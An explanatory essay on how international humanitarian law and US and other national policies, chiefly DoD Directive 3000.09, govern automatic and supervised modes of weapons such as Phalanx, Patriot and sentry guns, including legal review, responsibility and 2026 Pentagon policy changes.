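Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), an operator who can't watch all his drones closely still has duties towards the people they might hit, and so does a crew that leaves its gun in automatic mode. These duties apply to defence too. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A Patriot crew that fires at an incoming missile is therefore carrying out an attack and must follow the same rules as the crew that launched the missile.

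Ships are a partial exception, because under the same article the Protocol's rules on attacks cover fighting at sea or in the air only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. A Phalanx firing in mid-ocean instead comes under the customary law of naval warfare, which has similar rules on whom a ship may attack and what care it must take.

The definition of an attack is harder to apply when a defender diverts a weapon without destroying it. Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, discusses such a case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). An army jams the satellite navigation of drones heading for its headquarters, and one of them crashes into a block of flats. The lawyer William Boothby has argued about similar operations in cyber warfare that parrying a weapon is not an attack, because the violence is still the enemy's.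 Nijs replies that parrying is an attack if it foreseeably causes physical harm. His view seems better, because otherwise an army could push drones into a crowded district without weighing the harm against the military gain. Shooting a drone down with a gun is more clearly an attack, since the gun destroys the drone itself. According to Nijs, the defender, not the attacker, then has to take the falling debris into account.

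The law's requirements also depend on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that starts when someone activates the weapon, because nobody has to be involved after that. Others disagree, but if the ICRC is right, then before putting a Phalanx in automatic mode for a four-hour watch, a captain must be satisfied that any shot it might fire during the watch would be lawful, allowing for changes he can reasonably foresee.

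### What the rules ask of the person who activates the weapon

The principle of distinction allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An operator who switches on a weapon's automatic mode has to apply this rule to a description of targets, rather than to a person in his sights as he could with a rifle. He therefore needs to know what the target profile contains and what else in the area might match it. There may be almost nothing else that matches when a Phalanx is used in the open ocean, but the operator of a Patriot near an airport needs to know how the software would classify a descending airliner.

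A commander can break the law without meaning to hit any civilians. Article 51 of the Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC gives the example of activating a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it. It also considers it indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. An Aegis captain who cannot tell how a dozen doctrine statements will combine would have some difficulty meeting that test, at least near a busy coast.

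Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. An operator who approves a shot can consider who is below the target at that moment, but a commander who sets a weapon to fire automatically has to consider who might be there at any time while it is on, including on market day. The ICRC adds that the advantage must justify each strike separately unless several strikes serve one larger attack, such as destroying the radars of a single air defence system.

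Finally, Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a ship's crew may have to check the track of a subsonic missile but not that of a supersonic one.

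The ICRC argues that a commander can't excuse a missing precaution by saying the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower mode or another weapon is feasible and safer for civilians, the law may require it. This is probably the most useful rule for choosing between automatic and semi-automatic fire, because it doesn't depend on a general view about autonomy. Under this rule, automatic mode is easier to justify against a supersonic missile than against a person who will take several minutes to reach a fence.

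Some states think the ICRC takes the duty to cancel attacks too far, and that a general requirement of live supervision could outlaw ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. But a duty to do what is feasible doesn't by itself require every weapon to be recallable. Armies can't recall a bullet, for example, though they can check the target before firing it.

### Why targets that are military by nature are easier

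Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A warship or a missile contributes to military action by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel by its present use as a barracks, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it. A sensor can recognise a hotel or a bridge, but whether either is a lawful target depends on the soldiers inside or the enemy's plans, which may change within an hour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only during that use, and a similar truck on the same road may be full of people fleeing.

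Objects that are military by nature also tend to look different from civilian ones. Few civilian objects resemble a cruise missile in flight, and a missile heading for a ship nearly always passes the second test as well, because shooting it down protects the ship. But a target profile can still match something the law protects, such as a tank in a museum or a military medical helicopter with the same shape and speed as a transport helicopter.

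Small drones are harder to classify. Nijs treats one-way attack drones as military by nature, which is reasonable for aircraft built around a warhead. An off-the-shelf quadcopter, however, becomes a military objective through its use. Soldiers may use one to drop grenades while a journalist or a farmer flies the same model nearby, and a radar that measures size and speed can't distinguish between them. A commander who could lawfully set an automatic gun against cruise missiles may therefore break the law if he widens its target profile to include every small drone over a town.

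### Surrender and the wounded

Soldiers are lawful targets until they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of the Protocol protects people who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises that a person is out of the fight or should have recognised it in the circumstances, so an army can't escape it by using a sensor that can't detect wounds.

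No single gesture means surrender everywhere. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France take a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it only as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lowers his rifle to surrender may also move much like one who is about to raise it.

The problem gets worse if an army uses many automatic guns. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In the ICRC's view, using large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that can't recognise the wounded could violate this rule too, depending on how an army used them.

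Missile defences raise the issue less often, but Article 42 protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. A Phalanx with a high minimum target speed would not fire on a parachutist, but a gun adjusted to engage slow or hovering drones might, so its crew would need another way to exclude parachutists.

### A base defence gun over a town

Suppose an air base stands at the edge of a town, and a gun like the land version of the Phalanx protects it from mortar shells. The commander has to decide whether to leave the gun in automatic mode overnight.

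Shooting at incoming mortar shells is an attack under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I. Distinction is relatively easy because a mortar shell is military by nature and hard to mistake for an aircraft. The commander still has to know whether anything unusual will be over the base that night and whether it could match the weapon's target profile.

Whether a weapon complies with the ban on indiscriminate attacks depends heavily on its ammunition. A commander could do little to limit where solid naval rounds land, and so needs rounds that self-destruct.

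For proportionality, he can make a rough estimate of the expected injuries from rounds that fail to destroy themselves:

E = b × r × f × c

Here b is the number of bursts, r the number of rounds in each burst, f the share of rounds that fail to explode in the air, and c the chance that a failed round injures a civilian. If a burst has 300 rounds, 1% of them fail, and c is one in 200 (an invented value), the expected number of civilian injuries is 0.015 per burst, or about one for every 67 bursts. Few people would call that excessive if the incoming shell might hit a barracks full of soldiers. It is harder to justify if the shell will land on an empty runway, so software that predicts the impact point would help the commander comply with the law.

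After a long siege, townspeople may judge the risk differently, because two hundred bursts would be expected to cause three injuries even though each burst looked acceptable. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC maintains, no single proportionality judgement covers the total. But the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to the whole operation, and a commander who keeps finding live rounds in the streets ought to change how it is conducted.

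The rule also doesn't specify how to weigh the civilians whom the gun protects. Stopping a shell that is falling towards houses may save more civilians than the burst endangers, but protecting them isn't obviously a *military* advantage. It would be strange if the law forbade the shot for that reason. A sensible reading would compare the harm the burst is likely to cause with what would happen to the same people if the gun didn't fire.

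The commander has the most to decide about precautions. He can block the sector over the hospital, sound a siren to send people indoors, and use another interceptor if it drops less debris. If the shells come from far enough away for an operator to check the sky and approve each burst, the commander should probably use semi-automatic mode. If the attackers fire ten shells at once from nearby, automatic mode may be the only one that works.

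Article 58 requires armed forces, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives such as air bases in or near densely populated areas. Moving an air base during a war is rarely feasible, but a government has more freedom when choosing where to build one.

### Legal review of a weapon with many settings

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers buyers as well as makers. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have reportedly bought the Super aEgis II, are both parties to the Protocol, so they can't simply rely on South Korea's review.

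By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States, which developed the Phalanx and Patriot, or Israel, which developed Iron Dome. Most of its rules on attacks still bind both countries as customary law, but lawyers disagree on whether the duty to review weapons does. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted.

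The SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found that relatively few states were known to conduct regular reviews. Each state does its own, with no agreed standards or international oversight. An importing state may also lack engineers who can examine the software, or the information they would need from the manufacturer.

A reviewer who approves "the gun" has approved very little if the crew can change what it does. Small changes to the base gun above could alter the legal result:

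| Change | Consequence | Rule most affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid rounds replace self-destructing ones | Whole rounds fall on the town | Indiscriminate attacks |
| Crew lowers the minimum target speed | Light aircraft may match the profile | Distinction |
| Crew unblocks the sector over the hospital | More people are under the line of fire | Proportionality |
| Crew selects automatic mode | Nobody checks the sky before each burst | Precautions |

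Testing every combination of a weapon's settings is impractical. A gun with five settings, each with four possible values, has 1,024 (4⁵) configurations. To show with 95% confidence that just one configuration misidentifies fewer than one object in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. They can reduce the work by simulating engagements and concentrating on the settings that matter, but a simulation includes only the easily misidentified objects that its designers thought of.

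A workable review would instead approve a range of settings for particular places, such as automatic fire at sea against targets above a certain speed, and prohibit all others. The armed forces would then have to build those limits into the software or teach them to crews. The ICRC maintains that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. An update that adds a new class of target clearly requires a new review under this standard. It is less clear whether a sailor lowering the speed threshold by 50 metres a second does, although the effect may be the same.

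Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also identify a disagreement about what reviewers should test. Some would test whether the machine can apply the rules, for example by telling a soldier from a civilian. Others would test whether its controls and predictability let a person apply them. A weapon with a very accurate classifier could pass the first test but fail the second because its crew did not understand how it worked.

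### Does the law already require human control of each attack?

In 2019 the group of experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The agreement did not settle whether a person must make the judgements that the law requires.

The ICRC reads the law as requiring human judgement about the context to decide whether an attack is lawful, and says nobody can delegate that judgement to software. It points out that Additional Protocol I addresses some duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the ICRC does not read existing law as requiring a person to approve each shot. A commander can make the judgement when activating the weapon, as long as limits on its targets, area and time are tight enough for the commander to foresee what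 it might do. The ICRC wants a new treaty to make such limits explicit.

In comments submitted in 2020 and summarised by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the United States, Israel and Russia put more weight on results. On this view, a user may rely on a machine that can reliably make the necessary distinctions in a particular setting. Supporters cite existing air defences, where a computer may sometimes be better placed than a person to take precautions. The American position does not make the machine legally responsible, however. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places the duties on people and does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

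The two sides would agree about a Phalanx firing at missiles in mid-ocean, but not about a future sentry gun that recognised surrender more reliably than a tired soldier. On the results-based view, letting that gun fire by itself could be lawful. The ICRC holds that better recognition would not replace human judgement, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a gun would pose no significant risk of violations of the law.

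The ICRC has the better reading of who must obey the rules, since the Protocol's drafters wrote them for people. The text is less clear about how close to the shot the human decision must be. Commanders make a decision whether they set a narrow profile ten minutes beforehand or a broad one ten hours beforehand. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac concluded that IHL does not settle, in general, what type and degree of human involvement it requires. This seems right, so anyone who wants to require human approval of every shot needs a new rule or an argument about the particular circumstances.

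Human Rights Watch argues that a machine without compassion cannot satisfy the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Critics reply that a machine without fear or anger may kill fewer people by mistake, and that public opinion is divided. States also disagree on whether the clause creates binding duties, so it is a weak basis for a specific ban.

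### Landmines as a precedent

States have regulated mines since at least 1907, when a Hague convention required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. This was an early version of a lost-link rule, and it set a numerical limit, which the current American directive on autonomous weapons does not.

The CCW's rules on landmines, which states tightened in 1996, cover the area around the mines and how long they stay live. An army that lays long-lasting anti-personnel mines must mark the edge of the minefield, keep civilians out with a fence or other means, and have soldiers monitor the area. Anti-personnel mines laid outside such areas must destroy themselves. At least 90% must do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

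A special rule covers mines that stand above ground and blast fragments in one direction, such as the American Claymore. Soldiers may use them for up to 72 hours without the fence if their unit is right beside the mines and monitors the area to keep civilians out. These conditions would suit an automatic sentry gun quite well. South Korea and Israel have accepted the CCW's mine rules, but those rules don't apply to guns.

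Most states later decided that marking and fencing mines was not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines altogether, and defines them as mines set off by the victim. Its members may not use a Claymore that explodes when someone walks into a tripwire, but they may use the same device if a soldier watches the path and presses a switch to detonate it.

A sentry gun resembles a Claymore set off by a switch when it is in semi-automatic mode, and one set off by a tripwire when it is in automatic mode. The convention doesn't ban the gun even in automatic mode, because it covers munitions that explode in response to a person, and a machine gun fires bullets. A supporter of automatic guns could add that much of the suffering from mines came years after the fighting, when nobody remembered where they were, whereas an army can find its sentry gun and turn it off. This is a good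 reason to treat guns less severely than mines once a war is over, but it does not protect wounded soldiers while the gun is on.

The ban has also lost five members because of the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the convention, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention doesn't provide for suspension and a state at war can't complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. The five states that left are still bound by the CCW's rules on fencing, monitoring and self-destruction.

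The withdrawals suggest that governments will abandon a ban on a useful weapon when they feel threatened enough. The ICRC similarly concludes that military powers are reluctant to renounce a weapon before their rivals do. It thinks the most successful bans came before armies had started using the weapon, as with blinding lasers. Missile defences are already in use, so it is too late to ban them at that stage.

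### Responsibility when a supervised weapon errs

Suppose an air defence system in automatic mode shoots down an airliner while an operator is watching. A machine can't commit a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person did. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, this generally requires proof of intent and knowledge. An operator who had six seconds to intervene and believed a screen that showed an attacking aircraft would have had neither the intent nor the knowledge required.

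The commander who chose automatic mode is a more likely defendant, especially if he knew that an airway crossed the engagement zone. But knowing about the risk may not be enough under the Rome Statute, because it is different from intending to hit an airliner. Additional Protocol I requires that the person acted "wilfully", which many lawyers take to include recklessness, so a national court applying that standard might convict him. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to control their subordinates, but normally only if a subordinate committed a crime.

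A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, usually without any need to prove intent. If they break the law, the state must end the violation, give assurances that it won't happen again where needed, and make reparation for the harm. But lawyers generally judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a careful mistake may break no rule and create none of these duties, even if hundreds of people die. A government can still choose to pay, as the United States did when it gave $61.8 million to the families of those killed in 1988 on the Iranian airliner, without accepting legal liability.

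Several people may have contributed to an error: the engineer who wrote the classification rules, the officer who approved the settings, the instructor who taught the crew to trust the system, and the operator who did not stop it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states would hold a single commander responsible for the decision, while others accept that responsibility is spread along the chain of command. Critics fear that spreading responsibility leaves nobody fully responsible. Either approach needs a record of who activated the weapon, in which mode and with what target profile. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell whether the error came from a bad setting or a bad decision.

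Friendly fire generally does not violate the rules on attacks, because those rules concern violence against the adversary. If an army accidentally shoots down its own jet, it may still use its own military law to discipline the crew that fired.

### Borders and other uses outside armed conflict

In an armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger to anyone. Human rights law gives police much less freedom. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, from 1990, allow intentional lethal fire only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and normally require a clear warning first. Killing an unarmed man for climbing a border fence violates that standard whether a computer or a person fires the gun, so requiring a human operator is not enough to meet it.

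The European Court of Human Rights has considered a device similar to an automatic sentry gun. East Germany fitted parts of its border fence with devices that fired metal fragments when someone disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted former East German leaders over deaths at the border. The European Court upheld the convictions in 2001, and criticised the border's mines and automatic-fire devices in particular for their automatic and indiscriminate effect.

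In peacetime, states that operate missile defences must also follow an amendment to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, subject to their rights under the UN Charter. If a ship's missiles were left in automatic mode on a peacetime patrol and hit a civil aircraft by mistake, the navy would find this much harder to justify than the same mistake made while the ship was under attack.

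It isn't always obvious which body of law applies, because soldiers may do police work during a war or an occupation, as they do with the remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, so an army that fires tear gas from a turret into a camp has to justify it as law enforcement.

Which law applies at the Korean border is also uncertain because the 1953 armistice stopped the fighting without a peace treaty. Both the law of armed conflict and the policing standard protect an unarmed civilian who crosses. The difference matters more for a North Korean soldier who walks south alone, still carrying his rifle, and has not yet made clear that he wants to defect. A South Korean soldier could treat him as a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, but under the policing standard would have to wait until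 the man threatened someone's life.

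## What do national policies allow, and who must approve it?

The law of armed conflict does not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon, and governments settle much of that through policy. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. This internal order binds the department's officials and forces, and the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

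The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or any other type of weapon, and it doesn't require a human "in the loop", a phrase that never appears in it. People often say otherwise. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls both the ban and the requirement myths, and says many people inside the Pentagon believed in the ban. Horowitz directed the office that rewrote the directive, so he has an interest in defending it, but the text supports him on both points.

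Officials reinforce the second belief. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe what commanders do now, but the directive doesn't require them to continue.

### What the directive requires of every weapon

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they search for their target after launch, provided that the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A missile fired at a lone warship in the open ocean easily meets this condition, but the same missile works as an autonomous weapon if the crew fires it into a crowded strait and lets it pick a ship. The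 directive does not cover mines, although the ICRC regards them as autonomous weapons.

The directive requires that commanders and operators of any weapon it covers be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that a person must make an informed decision before force is used, which can be well before the shot. He says a person normally controls the Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can handle. On his account, the commander who authorised the gun's use and the sailor who changed the mode have both exercised judgement. Boulanin and Verbruggen assumed instead that close-in guns usually run in automatic mode. Horowitz was better placed to know, but he cites no naval order, and practice may vary with the threat.

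On this reading, it is hard to think of a weapon that would fail the standard if somebody made an informed decision to use it. The directive's more specific requirements may therefore restrict weapons more. For example, trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's state, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Aegis operators who told Montgomery that they didn't understand how doctrine statements interact could reasonably say that their system fell short of these requirements.

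Engineers must also verify the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must check that any software change made after the first operational tests hasn't weakened the safety features. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. This rule suits guns with many settings, because adding an automatic mode creates a new state even if the hardware stays the same. But the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much of this later testing is done. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the latest budget request would cut the funding of the director's office by two-thirds.

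The directive also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of ten officials developing ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, so they probably had not planned for it. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and several were tools for surveillance or planning rather than weapons.

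### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need the agreement of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Each time, all three must verify that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogramme it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

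Most missile defences escape this review. A weapon that can fire by itself is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions.
- It selects and engages only materiel, which means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against attacks that leave little time or arrive in large numbers.
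- It defends an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It is looser in one respect, because it doesn't mention urgent or massed attacks. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers, are exempt even without supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously.

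Applied to familiar weapons, the text gives these results:

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx firing automatically at missiles from a crewed ship | No | Supervised local defence against materiel |
| Patriot firing automatically to protect an air base | No | The base has people in it |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |
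| Sentry gun that people fire by remote control, with no automatic mode | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Sentry gun firing automatically at people | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Loitering munition that hunts for vehicles by itself | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |

Because the exemption excludes human targets, an automatic sentry gun needs approval from senior officials, but it isn't forbidden. Exempt weapons can still kill people, since the Pentagon classes aircraft and ships as materiel. A Patriot that fires automatically at a piloted jet therefore qualifies for the exemption.

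The other conditions are also unclear. A single slow drone photographing an air base may not count as an urgent or mass attack, so a gun that shot it down automatically might fall outside the exemption. A whole city is not obviously an "installation". A tank's active protection system qualifies only if its crew can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The crew can prevent a second mistaken shot but not the first, and the directive doesn't specify how much damage is acceptable.

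A weapon's category can also depend on what its owner intends. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could act autonomously but remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Such a weapon might avoid senior review while keeping its automatic functions. Commanders in the field would then need approval to use it autonomously outside the exemptions. This requirement restricts commanders by order, without a technical barrier in the weapon to enforce it.

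In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. Testing and a separate legal review are still required. Legislative text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make federal law require notification of these waivers, which would make them harder to use unnoticed.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

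The Pentagon presented the 2023 version of the directive as a modest update. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" at the time, according to Breaking Defense. Garamone (2023) reported in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical but considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

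The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to intervention by a "human operator", and the new one has only "operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same and the change is less alarming than it looks. Similarly, the old exemption for defensive weapons excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the new one has much the same effect because it covers only materiel.

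In 2012 the exemptions covered the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The new text adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the place it protects. A launcher 20 km from the base it defends can now be exempt, although its operators may know less about who lives under its missiles' flight paths. These additions probably loosened the limits on existing kinds of weapon more than any other change except the omission of the sentence on lost links.

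Other changes tightened or clarified the rules. The new version requires AI functions to follow the department's ethical principles. It also specifies when an approved weapon needs another review, for instance after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings. A new working group advises the reviewers and can tell a military service whether its weapon needs approval.

### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

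The 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force. The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. Almost two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and no replacement had become public by early December. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the guidance may have changed in secret.

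The memorandum orders officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The update could satisfy both demands by speeding up the paperwork while preserving the ability to shut a system down. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States might lose its bases in the country where such an accident happened, which would give an enemy a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

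### New doctrine, faster approvals and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose their targets. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine describes present practice as a human initiating each action and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also reports that, according to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Phalanx missile defence already operates with a person monitoring it when in automatic mode, but applying this arrangement to targeting in general, where the targets include buildings and people, would be new.

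The doctrine does not approve any weapon. It discusses these systems in a chapter on the future, warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible. American doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. This doctrine's main effect on the limits will probably be indirect, because officers who plan and buy weapons now have a document that treats human initiation as a stage to move beyond.

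Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on 5 November 2026 instructing officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It updates a September memo, which the department summarised in a release that appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the September version, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

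Much of this is sensible, because a second review of an identical gun in an identical role would add little, and the September memo left the rules on operational use unchanged. But officials have an incentive to approve, since only refusals must be explained to the task force. The ordinary safety and legal reviews are also the main checks left on a supervised gun that the directive exempts from senior approval. If the services treat a desert base and a base beside a town as the same "use case", a review for the first could clear the gun for the second, where its rounds could fall on residents.

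Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the president can create the command under existing law, but that its planned budget and buying powers may need legislation. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support as doubtful.

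The command could not approve its own autonomous weapons unless someone rewrote the directive, which leaves that decision to the under secretaries and the vice chairman. The command's head, as a combatant commander, would also have to keep weapons within the uses already approved. But the command would be a powerful advocate for faster approval, and the directive provides for no equally senior officer whose main job is to slow approval down.

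### Britain, France, Israel, South Korea and China

No other major military power has published anything as detailed as the American directive. Britain's defence ministry set out its policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022 and added internal instructions, JSP 936, in 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the policy as calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" and the instructions as requiring "appropriate human oversight". France's defence minister promised in 2019 not to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine, and the ministry's ethics committee explained in 2021 what that should mean. Israel, South Korea and China have mostly stated their policies in papers and speeches for United Nations meetings, including a 2022 Chinese paper that distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons.

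| State | What it rules out | What it allows for defence | How binding it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Weapons without meaningful human involvement suited to the context | Fire faster than a person could react, for example to protect a ship from hypersonic missiles | Internal instructions that the ministry can rewrite |
| France | Lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation outside human command | Automatic identification and engagement within limits that commanders set | A minister's promise and an advisory opinion |
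| Israel | No particular type of weapon | Autonomous functions, with human judgement suited to the case | Diplomatic statements; military orders are mostly secret |
| South Korea | No particular type, though it is wary of removing meaningful human control | Little public detail | Diplomatic statements; its general AI law exempts defence |
| China | Lethal weapons that nobody can stop, that kill indiscriminately and that teach themselves new functions | A high degree of autonomy, if people can suspend the weapon at any time | A diplomatic paper, not a published military order |

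None of these policies would stop a navy from leaving a close-in gun in automatic mode. The French and Chinese prohibitions are so narrow that they may not affect any weapon now in service. China's is the narrower of the two. Its paper lists five features of an unacceptable weapon: lethality, full autonomy, the impossibility of stopping it, indiscriminate killing and self-directed learning. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable.

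The policies differ more over an automatic sentry gun. Under the American directive, it would need approval from senior officials. Britain would judge the human involvement case by case, while France's committee would want commanders to set the gun's targets, area and hours of operation. Under China's wording, the gun might be acceptable if someone could switch it off and its use complied with the law of armed conflict. South Korea, which has developed two such guns, has published no comparable position. Its diplomatic statement expressing wariness about losing human control is consistent with the army's account of the SGR-A1, but wouldn't stop DODAAM from selling a gun with an automatic mode abroad.

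### From policy to a setting on the console

A sailor choosing a mode at a Phalanx panel follows rules of engagement rather than consulting Directive 3000.09. These rules are the force's own orders on when its members may fire and at what. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates a weapon to follow them. They are usually secret and can be much stricter than national policy.

Air defence units in the United States and NATO commonly receive one of three standard orders. Each tells the crew what it may shoot at, and the crew then has to find settings that match:

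| Order | What the crew may engage | A setting that could carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons hold | Only targets attacking it, or those it receives a formal order to engage | Launchers on standby |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | Human approval, or automatic fire with a narrow missile profile |
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | Automatic fire, with IFF replies and safe corridors to exclude friends |

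Suppose an aircraft with a broken transponder flies towards a battery, and nothing shows whether it is hostile or friendly. With the same radar data, the crew may fire under "weapons free", which allows fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, but not under "weapons tight", which requires the aircraft to be identified as hostile. A commander can switch between these orders by radio, and doing so may change the risk to the pilot more than any revision of the directive has.

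Who may give approval depends on how authority has been delegated. American unit commanders normally keep both the right and the duty to defend their own unit, so a captain can switch the ship's Phalanx to automatic mode without asking Washington. This is why the order that barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence, was unusual. A government may reserve other decisions for itself, such as whether to fire at aircraft that threaten somebody else's ship.

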